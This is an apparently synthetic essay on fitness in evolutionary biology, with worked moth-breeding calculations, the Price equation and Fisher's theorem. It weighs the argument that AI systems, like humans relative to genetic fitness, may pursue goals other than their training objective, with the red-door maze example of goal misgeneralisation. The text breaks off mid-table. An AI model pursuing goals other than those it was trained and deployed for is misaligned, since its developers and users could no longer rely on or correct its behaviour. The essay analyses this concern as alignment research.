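# Genetic fitness as a measure of selection strength, and what follows for comparisons between evolution and AI training

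## What fitness means and the argument built on it

In evolutionary biology, fitness is the number of offspring, or of gene copies, that the bearers of an inherited variant can expect to contribute to the next generation. Biologists use it to express how strongly natural selection favours one variant over another. Several well-known writers on AI risk argue that evolution optimised human beings for genetic fitness, that human beings do not pursue it, and that AI systems may likewise fail to pursue what their developers train them for. The strength of this argument depends partly on what fitness is, which biologists and philosophers still dispute.

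### The biological terms

A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles or gene variants. In the peppered moth, one allele makes the wings light and another makes them dark. A moth inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and this pair is its genotype, for example light-light or light-dark. A trait is any feature in which organisms can differ, like wing colour or a squirrel's habit of hoarding nuts. A population is a group whose members breed with one another, such as the peppered moths in one wood.

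Natural selection occurs when members of a population differ in some heritable trait and the difference affects how many offspring they leave. When factory soot blackened English cities, birds noticed and ate more of the light moths, so dark moths left more offspring and the dark allele spread. Mutation, migration and luck also change how common an allele is, but most biologists count those separately from selection. For example, if lightning kills one of two identical twins, that isn't selection, because the twins have the same heritable traits.

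Absolute fitness is the expected number of offspring. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives the example of moths whose offspring have a 1% chance of surviving to breed. Each survivor has 300 offspring, so the fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If an allele for dark wings raises survival to 1.33%, its carriers have a fitness of about 4.

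Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by a reference value, here the population average. If the two kinds of moth are equally common, the average is 3.5, so the light type has a relative fitness of 0.86 and the dark type 1.14. Ignoring the complications of sexual reproduction, a type's share of the next generation is its present share times its relative fitness, a rule that *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* describes as standard in population genetics. The dark type's share rises from 50% to 57% in one generation and reaches almost 90% after seven. Absolute fitness helps to predict whether a population will die out, as *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains, while relative fitness helps to predict whether a new mutation will take over. A type can have the highest relative fitness in a population that is heading for extinction.

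Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own reproduction. The classic puzzle is why foul taste evolved in caterpillars. A bird has to bite a caterpillar to taste it, which is too late to save that caterpillar, but the bird may then avoid its siblings on the same leaf. Biologists weight the relatives' gain by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. If the bitten caterpillar loses one expected offspring and its full siblings gain three between them, the net effect is −1 + 3 × ½ = +½, so an allele for foul taste can spread. Hamilton treated inclusive fitness as a property of an individual organism, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that some later theorists attach it to a trait or a whole lineage.

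### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets the parameters, rather than a person. It runs the network on examples and scores the output. The score is called a loss if it measures error, and a reward if it grades behaviour and the program uses it to make that behaviour more or less likely. After each round, the program changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual method for calculating these changes is gradient descent.

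An AI system eventually meets situations unlike those in its training, a difference engineers call distribution shift. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a maze. Training rewards a program for reaching doors, and every door happens to be red, so "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two rules lead to different places, and no one can tell from the training score which rule the program has learned.

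Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised *for* from what the system itself optimises, if it optimises anything. A bottle cap, for example, holds water in well because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does no searching itself.

### The argument from evolution

With the steps written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection optimised human beings for inclusive genetic fitness.
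2. Human beings do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They pursue good food, sex, friendship and much else, and with modern technology (contraception is the usual example) they can have these without the offspring.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the respects that matter: both keep whatever produced good results, and neither directly chooses what the resulting system will want.
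4. So developers who train an AI system on some objective should not expect it to pursue that objective, least of all in situations unlike those of training.

Sotala's summary of the argument includes only the first, second and fourth steps. People often leave the similarity between training and selection unstated, although the conclusion about AI depends on it.

Hubinger and colleagues put the argument cautiously. They write that "to a first approximation" evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, yet people tend not to care how common their alleles are. In a footnote, they add that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist. They support their case about machine learning with other arguments later in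 the paper.

Three years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relied on the analogy far more heavily in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not create a system that keeps pursuing that function in new environments, and his evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness. He says this is what happened "in the only case we know about", and describes our ancestors as optimised very strictly for fitness alone. He also proposes a mechanism. A creature with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and suffers for them, so selection and training both correct beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that has produced the right behaviour in every case tested so far. That mechanism could hold even if human evolution were a bad example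 of it, so a defender of the conclusion does not have to rely on the evolutionary example alone.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) uses the comparison as its "central analogy" for the sharp left turn, a predicted event in which an AI system's abilities start to work far outside its training situations but its good behaviour does not. In Soares's account, apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, since they could not have reasoned about gene copies. Humans can reason about them, but did not switch to eating for the sake of their genes and show no wish to rewire themselves to do so. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, and the contrast is meant to show that ability and motive develop separately.

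Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without planning for winter. It argues that selection could produce an instinct to hoard far more easily than a brain that understands seasons, and that gradient descent similarly produces whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. It pairs this with the human liking for sugar, which once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk. Soares made the general point on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them reproduce became a large one once technology improved.

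The supplement describes passing on our genes as the "single, unified objective" for which our ancestors were "trained", but acknowledges in a footnote to the same discussion that natural selection "is not a particularly simple or unified process". These statements are in tension, and the first expresses a common view. *Evolution*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, also gives evolution a single clear criterion, relative reproductive fitness.

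### Sotala's reply, and an older version of it

Sotala disputes that criterion. Selection favours particular traits, and which traits it favours changes over time. Among English moths, it favoured light wings, then dark ones as soot built up, then light ones again once the air cleared. A biologist could say in each period that selection was raising the moths' fitness, but that statement would describe opposite changes in wing colour. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a separate target of selection. Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary moth-breeding programme.

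If this is right, it is no surprise that human minds do not pursue fitness. There is more reason to expect them to pursue the specific things selection favoured, such as the survival of their children, and by and large they do. Nature's selection criteria change, but developers who train a system to classify pictures keep the criterion fixed. Sotala therefore argues that the analogy, if it is evidence of anything here, supports the opposite conclusion about AI, that trained systems should tend to keep doing what training selected. Sotala calls this weak evidence, which seems about right.

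The reply has two weaknesses. Sotala's description of the favoured traits as "in an important sense chosen at random" is unfortunate, because chance may bring the mutation or the factory, but dark wings do better for a non-random reason once there is soot and hungry birds. More seriously, the match between past selection and present desires depends on how one describes the trait, so anyone who can pick the description afterwards can find as much of a match as they like. Human desires appear to match past selection if the trait is "caring about one's children", but not if it is "eating what nourishes".

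Sotala's support from biology is also modest, resting largely on a self-described light skim of two textbooks. But the central claim is much older than the AI debate. Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, argued that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions then in use, and cited the biologists J. B. S. Haldane, C. C. Li and John Maynard Smith in support of using it this way.

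The simplest of the four counts the offspring an organism actually leaves. It has the odd result that a twin killed young in an accident is less fit than its genetically identical sibling. Darwinian fitness, the usual notion, avoids this by taking the expected number. If *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of having *i* offspring, then in a species with two parents

*W* = ½ Σ *i P<sub>i</sub>*

where the half shares the credit between mother and father. Both twins now have the same fitness, because the average leaves out luck. A third definition, due to J. M. Thoday, is the probability that a line will still have descendants after some very long time, such as a hundred million years. It measures selection over that whole span, ignores whether the survivors number one or ten billion, and is next to impossible to estimate. Inclusive fitness is the fourth.

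Kimbrough was answering the old charge that "survival of the fittest" only means that survivors survive, which is a different complaint from Sotala's. Kimbrough replied that the theory of evolution can be stated without the word "fitness". In one formulation, selection occurs if and only if distinct genes reproduce at different rates for non-random reasons. The theory is then that this has often happened and has produced most species, which could have been false. Fitness is used afterwards, to measure how much selection there was. This is good support for Sotala on the ordinary notion of fitness. The support is weaker on inclusive fitness, the notion used in the AI argument, because Kimbrough treats it informally and mostly carries the conclusion over from the Darwinian case.

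Philosophers have since disagreed about whether fitness is only a measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, who wrote in 2002 that the fitness used for prediction is "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". It also reports wide agreement that an individual's fitness is a disposition, like fragility, that helps to cause the number of offspring. Sotala's point holds on either view, because something can have a disposition without anyone having the outcome as a goal, as when a fragile glass is disposed to break.

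### Three meanings of "target"

Calling fitness a measure of selection doesn't settle whether selection increases it, because a process can increase the quantity used to measure it. People use the word "target" for three different things, which makes this hard to see.

Sometimes the question is what selection favours in one population at one time. The answer is a trait, such as dark wings in a sooty wood. Researchers test such an answer by comparing the survival and reproduction of organisms with and without the trait, and by checking whether the advantage disappears when the surroundings change.

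People also use "target" for whatever the process as a whole maximises over many generations, if it maximises anything. The evidence here is mathematical and consists of theorems, their assumptions, and cases in which selection lowers the quantity it supposedly raises. Summaries of Hamilton's work differ. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* credits Hamilton with showing that inclusive fitness "was maximized", while *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* says it increases "under some assumptions". What selection maximises can also depend on the time span. Kimbrough mentions a fruit-fly gene that gives its bearers more offspring, all of them sterile, so selection favours it for a generation and then the line ends. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has proposed that selection maximises the persistence of lineages, with reproduction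 as one way of persisting.

Finally, "target" can mean what an organism wants. Plants want nothing, while a squirrel seems to want to bury nuts. For humans, the evidence is what people choose and what they say they are trying to do, especially where satisfying an old desire no longer leads to reproduction. Population genetics cannot supply this evidence, because an allele can spread among people who don't know that alleles exist.

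Yudkowsky and Soares find a wide gap between human wants and what evolution as a whole supposedly maximises, while Sotala finds a narrow gap between those wants and the traits that selection favoured. They could agree on every fact about human behaviour and still disagree about the lesson for AI. The same three things can be distinguished in AI training, namely what the whole process maximises, what each adjustment strengthens, and what the trained program pursues. In the red-door maze, the reward counts doors reached, and each adjustment strengthens the habit of walking up to red doors. Whether the program is pursuing doors or redness is unknown until someone tests it with a blue door.

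## What fitness does in the equations of selection

Working through Sotala's imaginary breeding programme by hand shows how fitness values are calculated. The same calculations apply to wild populations, where selection comes from birds or the weather instead of a breeder.

### One generation of moths

A breeder who likes pale wings starts with 100 moths: 36 light-light, 48 light-dark and 16 dark-dark. Of their 200 copies of the colour gene, 120 are light, so the light allele's share is 0.60.

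The breeder can't see the moths' genes, so she chooses by wing colour. All the light-light moths look pale enough to breed. So do 75% of the light-dark moths and 50% of the dark-dark ones, perhaps because other genes or the surroundings also affect colour. The breeder keeps 36 light-light, 36 light-dark and 8 dark-dark moths, or 80 in total.

Suppose each of these moths contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm, each carrying one copy of the gene). The light-light moths produce 3,600 light gametes. The light-dark moths are equally likely to pass on either allele, so they produce 1,800 gametes of each kind. The dark-dark moths produce 800 dark gametes. In total, 5,400 of the 8,000 gametes are light, so the light allele's share has risen to 0.675.

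Sotala gets the fitness of each allele by dividing the copies that come out by the copies that went in. For the light allele this is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and for the dark allele 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The average is 8,000 ÷ 200 = 40. The usual rule of selection then gives the new share:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness = 0.60 × 45 ÷ 40 = 0.675

The light allele's relative fitness is 45 ÷ 40 = 1.125, and the dark allele's is 0.8125.

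This calculation is circular because it takes the fitnesses from the gamete counts and then uses them to recover those counts. To predict anything, we need to get the fitnesses from another source, and here we can use the breeder's habits. A light allele has a 60% chance of sharing its moth with another light allele, in which case the moth certainly breeds, and a 40% chance of sharing it with a dark one, in which case the moth breeds 75% of the time. Its fitness, measured as its chance of getting into the breeding group, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. The dark allele's fitness is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the average is 0.80. The rule again gives 0.60 × 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 0.675, but now we can calculate it before any moth has bred.

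The two sets of fitnesses differ by a factor of 50, the number of copies that each allele in a breeding moth passes on. This factor doesn't affect the shares, because it multiplies the average as well. If every moth produced ten times as many gametes, the fitnesses would be 450 and 325, the average would be 400, and the light allele would still reach 0.675. Adding a constant does change the shares. With ten extra copies for each allele, the fitnesses would be 55 and 42.5, and the light allele would reach only 0.66. The shares depend only on the ratios between fitnesses, so a breeder could double the fitness of every allele in the population without doing any selection.

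### The Price equation

The rule above follows one allele at a time. Price (1970) found a form that works for any measurable property, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* the fitness of that type, *w̄* the average fitness, and *z<sub>i</sub>* whatever one wants to measure, such as wing length or the number of light alleles. By the usual rule, type *i* supplies a share *q<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>*/*w̄* of the next generation, so selection changes its share by *q<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*/*w̄* − 1). Multiplying each of these changes by *z<sub>i</sub>* and adding them up gives the change that selection makes to the average of *z*. The sum is equal to the covariance of fitness and *z*, divided by average fitness. With a second term for any difference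 between offspring and their parents, the whole equation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where E means the average over the population. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

For the moths, let *z* be the share of light alleles inside each moth, which is 1, ½ or 0. The average product of *z* and the chance of breeding is 0.36 × 1 × 1 + 0.48 × ½ × 0.75 + 0 = 0.54. The product of the averages is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The covariance is the difference, 0.06. Dividing it by the average chance of breeding, 0.80, gives 0.075, which is the rise from 0.60 to 0.675. *The Price equation program* (2018) expresses the same result more compactly by using relative fitness from the start, which makes the covariance itself 0.075.

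The second term is zero here because light-dark moths pass on both alleles equally often. If 60% of their gametes carried the light allele instead, a bias called meiotic drive, the second term would be 0.045 and the light allele would reach a frequency of 0.72. Kimbrough reports that biologists disagree about whether to call this selection. Sewall Wright did, while others treat it as a separate cause of change, like mutation. The choice affects the fitness figure, because the light allele's fitness is 48 if meiotic drive counts as selection and 45 if it doesn't.

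Price recommended the equation more for reasoning about evolution than for calculation. Anyone with a theory about why deer shed their antlers or why dolphins play can imagine a graph of offspring number against the relevant gene and ask whether the line would slope. If it wouldn't, the theory is probably wrong. Price also applied the equation to students on a course. If their IQs do not change while they study, the covariance between IQ and finishing the course gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish. The calculation is the same whether the college meant to weed out weaker students or did so unintentionally, for example by scheduling early lectures, because no term in the equation represents purpose.

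### The selection coefficient

Biologists often reduce the fitness difference between two alleles to a single number, the selection coefficient *s*. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, write it as the difference between the alleles' fitnesses divided by the average, and describe it as measuring "the strength and direction of selection". For the light allele,

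*s* = (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ 0.80 = 0.3125

and the change in its share is *pqs*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of the two alleles: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.3125 = 0.075. The factor *pq* is there because selection needs something to choose between. When one allele has disappeared, *pq* is zero and nothing changes, however fussy the breeder.

The same paper also uses the more common convention of comparing whole genotypes, with fitnesses of 1, 1 + *hs* and 1 + *s*. The number *h* is the effect of one copy of an allele relative to the effect of two. If dark-dark moths are the reference, the three fitnesses are 1, 1.5 and 2, so *s* is 1 and *h* is ½. The same breeder's preference therefore gives a selection coefficient of 0.3125 or 1, depending on the reference value. Neither figure is more correct, but either can confuse readers if it is quoted without its reference value.

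In a finite population, an allele's fate depends on chance as well as on *s*. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* describes J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that, under some simplifying assumptions, a new beneficial mutation escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore dies out about 98% of the time. More exactly, the probability is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so an allele can do worse than a rival with the same expected number of offspring if its actual number varies more.

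Johri and colleagues examine a shortcut that depends on this contest. Simulating a million animals is slow, so researchers simulate 10,000 and multiply *s* by 100. Because many outcomes depend only on *s* times the effective population size, the small simulation behaves much like the large population, but over fewer generations. The shortcut fails when selection is already strong, since a harmful mutation with *s* = −0.1 would be given an *s* of −10, which is meaningless. Here *s* sets the strength of selection, which is the use of fitness that Sotala and Kimbrough have in mind.

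### A second generation, and a change of taste

Suppose the moths mate at random and the breeder keeps choosing in the same way. With the light allele at 0.675, about 45.6% of the new moths are light-light, 43.9% are light-dark and 10.6% are dark-dark. The average chance of breeding has risen to 0.8375 and the light allele's chance to 0.919, but the allele's relative fitness has fallen to 0.919 ÷ 0.8375 = 1.097.

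| Generation | Light allele's share | Average chance of breeding | Light allele's relative fitness | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.125 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.838 | 1.097 | +0.065 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.870 | 1.075 | +0.055 |
| 4 | 0.796 | 0.898 | 1.057 | +0.045 |
| All moths light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The breeder's preference is the same in every row. The light allele's relative fitness falls because average fitness rises. A single light allele in an otherwise dark population would have a relative fitness of 1.5. When every moth is light, the allele's relative fitness is exactly 1, though the breeder would still be as likely as before to reject a dark moth.

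Part of this decline comes from measuring the light allele's fitness against the average. Measured against the dark allele, its advantage hardly changes: it is 1.38 times as fit in the first generation and 1.37 times in the second, and the ratio approaches 1.33. The falling numbers correctly show that each generation changes less than the one before, but they don't mean that the breeder is selecting less strongly, since the three genotypes' chances of breeding stay the same throughout.

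The Price equation could not have produced the table by itself. Frank discusses the complaint that the abstract equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection, and replies that any equation would lack it without further assumptions. The table assumed random mating and a breeder with constant taste. The allele fitnesses had to be recalculated each generation from the breeder's habits and the current mix of moths.

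If the breeder instead prefers dark moths, and accepts 50% of the light-light ones, 75% of the light-dark and all of the dark-dark, then in the original flock the light allele has a relative fitness of 0.857 and the dark allele 1.214. The covariance is −0.06. Dividing it by the average chance of breeding, now only 0.70, shows that the light allele's frequency falls by 0.086 to 0.514. The ranking of the alleles has reversed, although no gene has changed. With either preference, the average chance of breeding rises as selection proceeds, which biologists would call an increase in mean fitness. How general this is depends on what Fisher's theorem proves.

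Sotala concludes that it would be odd to call this optimising the moths for fitness, when the breeder wants pale wings. This is persuasive about the breeder, but in nature nobody has such a preference. Birds that select for dark wings in a sooty wood are only looking for food. A defender of the argument from evolution can reply that all cases of natural selection share only one thing, which is that some variants leave more copies than others, and say that this is what evolution is "for".

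That description is true, but it fits the lover of pale moths and the lover of dark ones equally well, so no one can predict next year's moths from it alone. The equations do not settle this, because they contain fitnesses and traits but do not indicate which trait caused the differences in fitness.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. Suppose a toy lets balls of several sizes fall through a set of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, since they got through, but selection *for* smallness, since size is why they got through. Painting the balls another colour would not change which ones reach the bottom.

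The same thing can happen to the moths. Suppose the light allele always sits on the same chromosome as an allele for long antennae, which the breeder has never noticed. The antenna allele then has the same covariance with fitness, 0.06, and also rises from 0.60 to 0.675. We can't tell from the algebra which allele the breeder is selecting for, but we could find out by experiment, such as by crossing the moths until some pale ones have short antennae and watching which the breeder keeps. Field biologists do something similar when they try to isolate the trait that affects fitness.

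Even the light allele falls under selection *of*, not selection *for*. The breeder selects for pale-looking wings. Half of the dark-dark moths get through because their wings look pale, and the light allele benefits because it usually produces such wings. The word "target" best fits what is selected *for*. By that standard, the target of the breeding programme is a pale appearance, and fitness measures how well each allele does under that selection.

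Sober and others treat selection as a force, alongside mutation, migration and drift (random change in how common alleles are). In *The natures of selection* (2010), Tim Lewens argues that Sober sometimes equates this force with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties. Lewens uses Sober's comparison of fitness to life expectancy to show that the two do not always occur together. A life expectancy combines every risk a person faces, so two people can have the same life expectancy for different reasons.

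Suppose the breeder still accepts every pale moth and half of the dark ones, but pale moths now lay 50 eggs each and dark moths lay 100. Both kinds then average 50 eggs per moth, counting the discarded ones. Their relative fitnesses are both 1 and their shares of the population don't change, so a biologist who looked only at the fitness figures would report no selection between them, even though the breeder is discarding half of the dark moths, as before.

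I take this to be the most useful correction to Sotala's slogan in the philosophical literature.

Fitness measures the net selection of a variant, with all its advantages and drawbacks added together. It does not measure how strongly selection favours a particular property such as paleness, so it can be flat while selection for that property is intense.

### Whether a mere measure explains anything

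If fitness only measures selection, saying that dark moths spread because they were fitter seems to explain nothing. Kimbrough was answering this old objection, which some biologists have invited by how they defined fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 defined the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

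Critics have made a similar charge against the Price equation. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank answers that the word "tautology" came from one of Frank's own earlier papers, where it meant only that the equation expresses one quantity in two equivalent ways. Much useful mathematics does that. Splitting a variance into components, for example, adds no new facts but can reveal a pattern that was hard to see.

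Frank is right that this is no defect in an equation, but in defending the equation he concedes that it does not supply causes. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) states that to call selection a covariance is "simply to express an algebraic relation". Frank also remarks that "natural populations have no intrinsic notion of fitness or rules of change". A modeller can start with fitnesses and deduce the next generation, or start with two generations and work back to the fitnesses.

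The moth example shows when a fitness figure explains something. The 45 and 32.5 only restate the result, because they are calculated from the gamete counts. The 0.90 and 0.65 are calculated from the breeder's habits, so they predict the result, and they have content because the prediction could fail. If by chance only 30 of the light-dark moths looked pale enough, instead of 36, and 11 of the dark-dark ones did, instead of 8, the light allele would reach 0.662. Fitnesses calculated from the actual counts would fit this perfectly, as they always must, and the Price equation would still balance, with the effect of chance included in the covariance. The predicted fitnesses would be slightly off.

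So a measure can be part of an explanation if we can determine it independently of the outcome. An actuary can use life expectancies to predict how many policyholders will die this year. Heart disease, car crashes and other hazards cause the deaths, and life expectancy summarizes those risks without being a cause itself. Similarly, the breeder's preference for pale wings explains why the light allele spreads, and fitness gives the size of the effect.

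The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example without such independent access. A biologist has estimated the fitnesses of two types at 7 to 3, but this year they leave equal numbers of offspring. Perhaps it was luck, or perhaps the estimate was wrong. Earlier counts cannot settle the question, because they might have been luck too. The biologist needs to know something about how the organisms cope with their surroundings, which philosophers call ecological fitness. With the moths, one could ask the breeder. Ecological fitness is hard to define. One proposal is that the fitter organism better solves the "design problems" in its environment, but nobody knows how to count design problems or to say what they are without mentioning descendants.

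### Fitness as a disposition

Philosophers' most popular reply to the tautology charge treats fitness as a propensity, a disposition that operates with a certain probability. An early version defines one organism as fitter than another in a given environment if it is more likely than not to leave more offspring. Since an organism can have this disposition and still leave fewer offspring through bad luck, "the fitter probably leaves more offspring" no longer merely restates what happened.

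It is hard to say exactly which disposition fitness is. A bird that hatches too many chicks may lose them all to hunger, so more immediate offspring can mean fewer descendants. Variation in the number of offspring matters too. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has 2 offspring every year and another alternates between 1 and 3. Both average 2, but after ten generations the steady line has 1,024 descendants and the erratic one has 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady line, which is the figure after nine doublings.) Brandon proposed subtracting "some function" of the variance from the expected number of offspring, with the function specified case by case. Other features of the distribution also matter, and the list of them may be endless, in which case the definition could never be completed.

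Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a way round this in 2013. They consider every possible line of descent *ω* from an organism, the probability Pr(*ω*) of each, and the size *φ*(*ω*, *t*) of the resulting population at a distant time *t*. Fitness is then

*F* = exp( lim<sub>*t*→∞</sub> (1/*t*) ∫ Pr(*ω*) ln *φ*(*ω*, *t*) d*ω* )

This is a long-run growth factor per generation. It is 2 for Brandon's steady organism and √3, or about 1.73, for the erratic one. An organism certain to have one offspring per generation has a fitness of 1, whereas one with an even chance of 0 or 2 has a fitness of 0, because its line almost surely dies out eventually. The definition handles the standard counterexamples, but it needs conditions of its own, including that the population does not behave chaotically. It is also far removed from anything a biologist could observe in a moth. The encyclopedia also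 raises the worry that the definition might only supply units for measuring fitness, without identifying what fitness is.

### Cause or statistic

Matthen and Ariew call fitness a measure and not a cause, and the philosopher Denis Walsh shares their statistical reading of it. On this reading, the causes are individual births, deaths and matings, and a trait's fitness is a summary of these across a population, useful for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such properties to the entropy of a gas, which is a property of the whole volume and not of any single molecule. Opponents such as Roberta Millstein and Christopher Stephens hold that selection and fitness are causes that act at the level of the population, while others think that fitness must be a causal property of individuals if it is to explain anything. Supporters of the statistical reading need to explain how the theory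 of natural selection can account for particular events without referring to causes.

The second generation of moths gives some support to each camp. The light allele's relative fitness fell from 1.125 to 1.097 only because the mix of moths had changed; no genotype became less likely to breed. It is hard to see how a number that changes for that reason could be a force acting on a moth. But a light-light moth's certainty of passing inspection is a fact about that moth and that breeder, and it helps to produce offspring. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which quantity should be called fitness. Working biologists seem able to do their work without settling this. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* includes a diagram that shows fitness as a shadow cast by genes, traits, environments and rates of birth and death. Its five authors disagree about whether fitness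 really is the shadow, or whether the other things are imperfect indications of a real property called fitness, but they agree that the diagram works on both views.

Most of Sotala's thesis also holds on both views. Arithmetic establishes that fitness expresses how fast selection changes an allele's share, and the calculation with the moths is the same whether or not one accepts the causal reading. The claim that the breeder selects for pale wings depends on which moths the breeder would keep if wing color varied independently of other traits, and the dispute doesn't affect that either.

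The dispute does matter to the stronger claim that fitness is *merely* a measure. On the statistical reading, this claim is correct. On the causal reading, fitness is a disposition that helps to produce offspring, so someone could argue that there is selection for fitness because it meets Sober's test of being a property that causes reproductive success.

This is the best philosophical reply open to defenders of the argument from evolution, but it helps them little. In the flock, being fit consists in looking pale to this breeder. Fitness is not a separate property that a moth could have more of while its wings, eggs and everything else about it stayed the same. The offspring inherit the light allele, so if the breeder's taste changes before they hatch, they will have pale wings without the advantage these gave their parents.

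## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Many biologists start from the assumption that natural selection maximises fitness, so they would be surprised to hear that fitness is only a measure of selection. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, by the philosopher Birch, quotes several textbooks on this point, including one in which Davies, Krebs and West write that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness".

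Biologists find the assumption useful, as *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes. They calculate what a perfectly adapted animal would do, such as how many eggs a bird would lay, and compare this with what real animals do. A large mismatch usually means that the biologists have missed something about the animal. The method doesn't require real organisms to be perfect, since even a broken watch is recognisably for telling the time. But Gardner argues that without some idea of what organisms are designed for, nobody could tell which number of eggs was best.

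If this is right, defenders of the argument from evolution can reply to Sotala that selection has a single target, which is fitness. Most population geneticists doubt it. Much of their disagreement with other biologists concerns a theorem that R. A. Fisher published in 1930.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher wrote that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so many readers thought he had proved that average fitness never falls. In 1972 Price showed that Fisher had meant something narrower. In the modern reading, the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection, with the environment held fixed, equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. For a population with separate generations, this is

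Δ<sub>S</sub>*w̄* = *V<sub>A</sub>*/*w̄*

where *w̄* is the average fitness at the start. To find *V<sub>A</sub>*, the additive genetic variance, one gives each allele a number, called its average effect, so that adding up an organism's alleles comes as close as possible to its fitness. *V<sub>A</sub>* is the variance of these sums, or their average squared distance from the mean. The left-hand side is the amount by which average fitness would change if selection altered the alleles' shares and every average effect stayed the same.

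The breeder's moths can be used to test the theorem. Their chances of breeding were 1, 0.75 and 0.5, so the light allele has an average effect of 0.5 and the dark allele 0.25. The variance is 0.03, and dividing it by the average chance of breeding, 0.80, gives 0.0375. The average rose by exactly this amount, from 0.80 to 0.8375. The theorem covers the whole change here because the breeder's taste doesn't change and each light allele adds the same amount to a moth's chance of breeding.

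The fundamental theorem of natural selection often covers only part of the change in average fitness. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, considers a population in which three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the total. The theorem gives an increase in average fitness of 0.0114 in the first generation. The actual increase is 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and 0.0220 if they fertilise themselves. Each genotype has the same number of offspring either way, so selection is equally strong. The actual increases differ because the two mating systems combine the alleles into different pairs.

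Changes in the environment make up the rest. Fisher used the word very broadly, to include rival species and even the make-up of the population itself, and he wrote of the "deterioration" of the environment as something to set against the gains from selection. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a neglected equation that Fisher printed ten pages after the theorem:

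d*M*/d*t* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*

*M* is average fitness, which Fisher measured as the birth rate minus the death rate. *W* is the additive genetic variance, *D* is the deterioration of the environment, and *M*/*C* is the effect of crowding, with *C* a constant. If *W* and *D* stay the same, *M* settles at *C*(*W* − *D*). When the environment deteriorates as fast as selection improves the population, *M* settles at zero, and the population neither grows nor shrinks. So Fisher did not think average fitness must always rise.

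### Bushes that turn into trees

In a textbook example, selection itself causes the deterioration. Some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Growing a trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, but while trees are rare, the extra light more than makes up for this. Once trees are common, they shade one another and all bear less fruit.

In an invented example, let *x* be the share of trees. A bush has 10 − 8*x* offspring, a tree has 11 − 8*x*, and offspring are the same type as their parent. Average fitness is then 10 − 7*x*.

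| Share of trees | Bush fitness | Tree fitness | Average fitness | Tree fitness ÷ bush fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1.10 |
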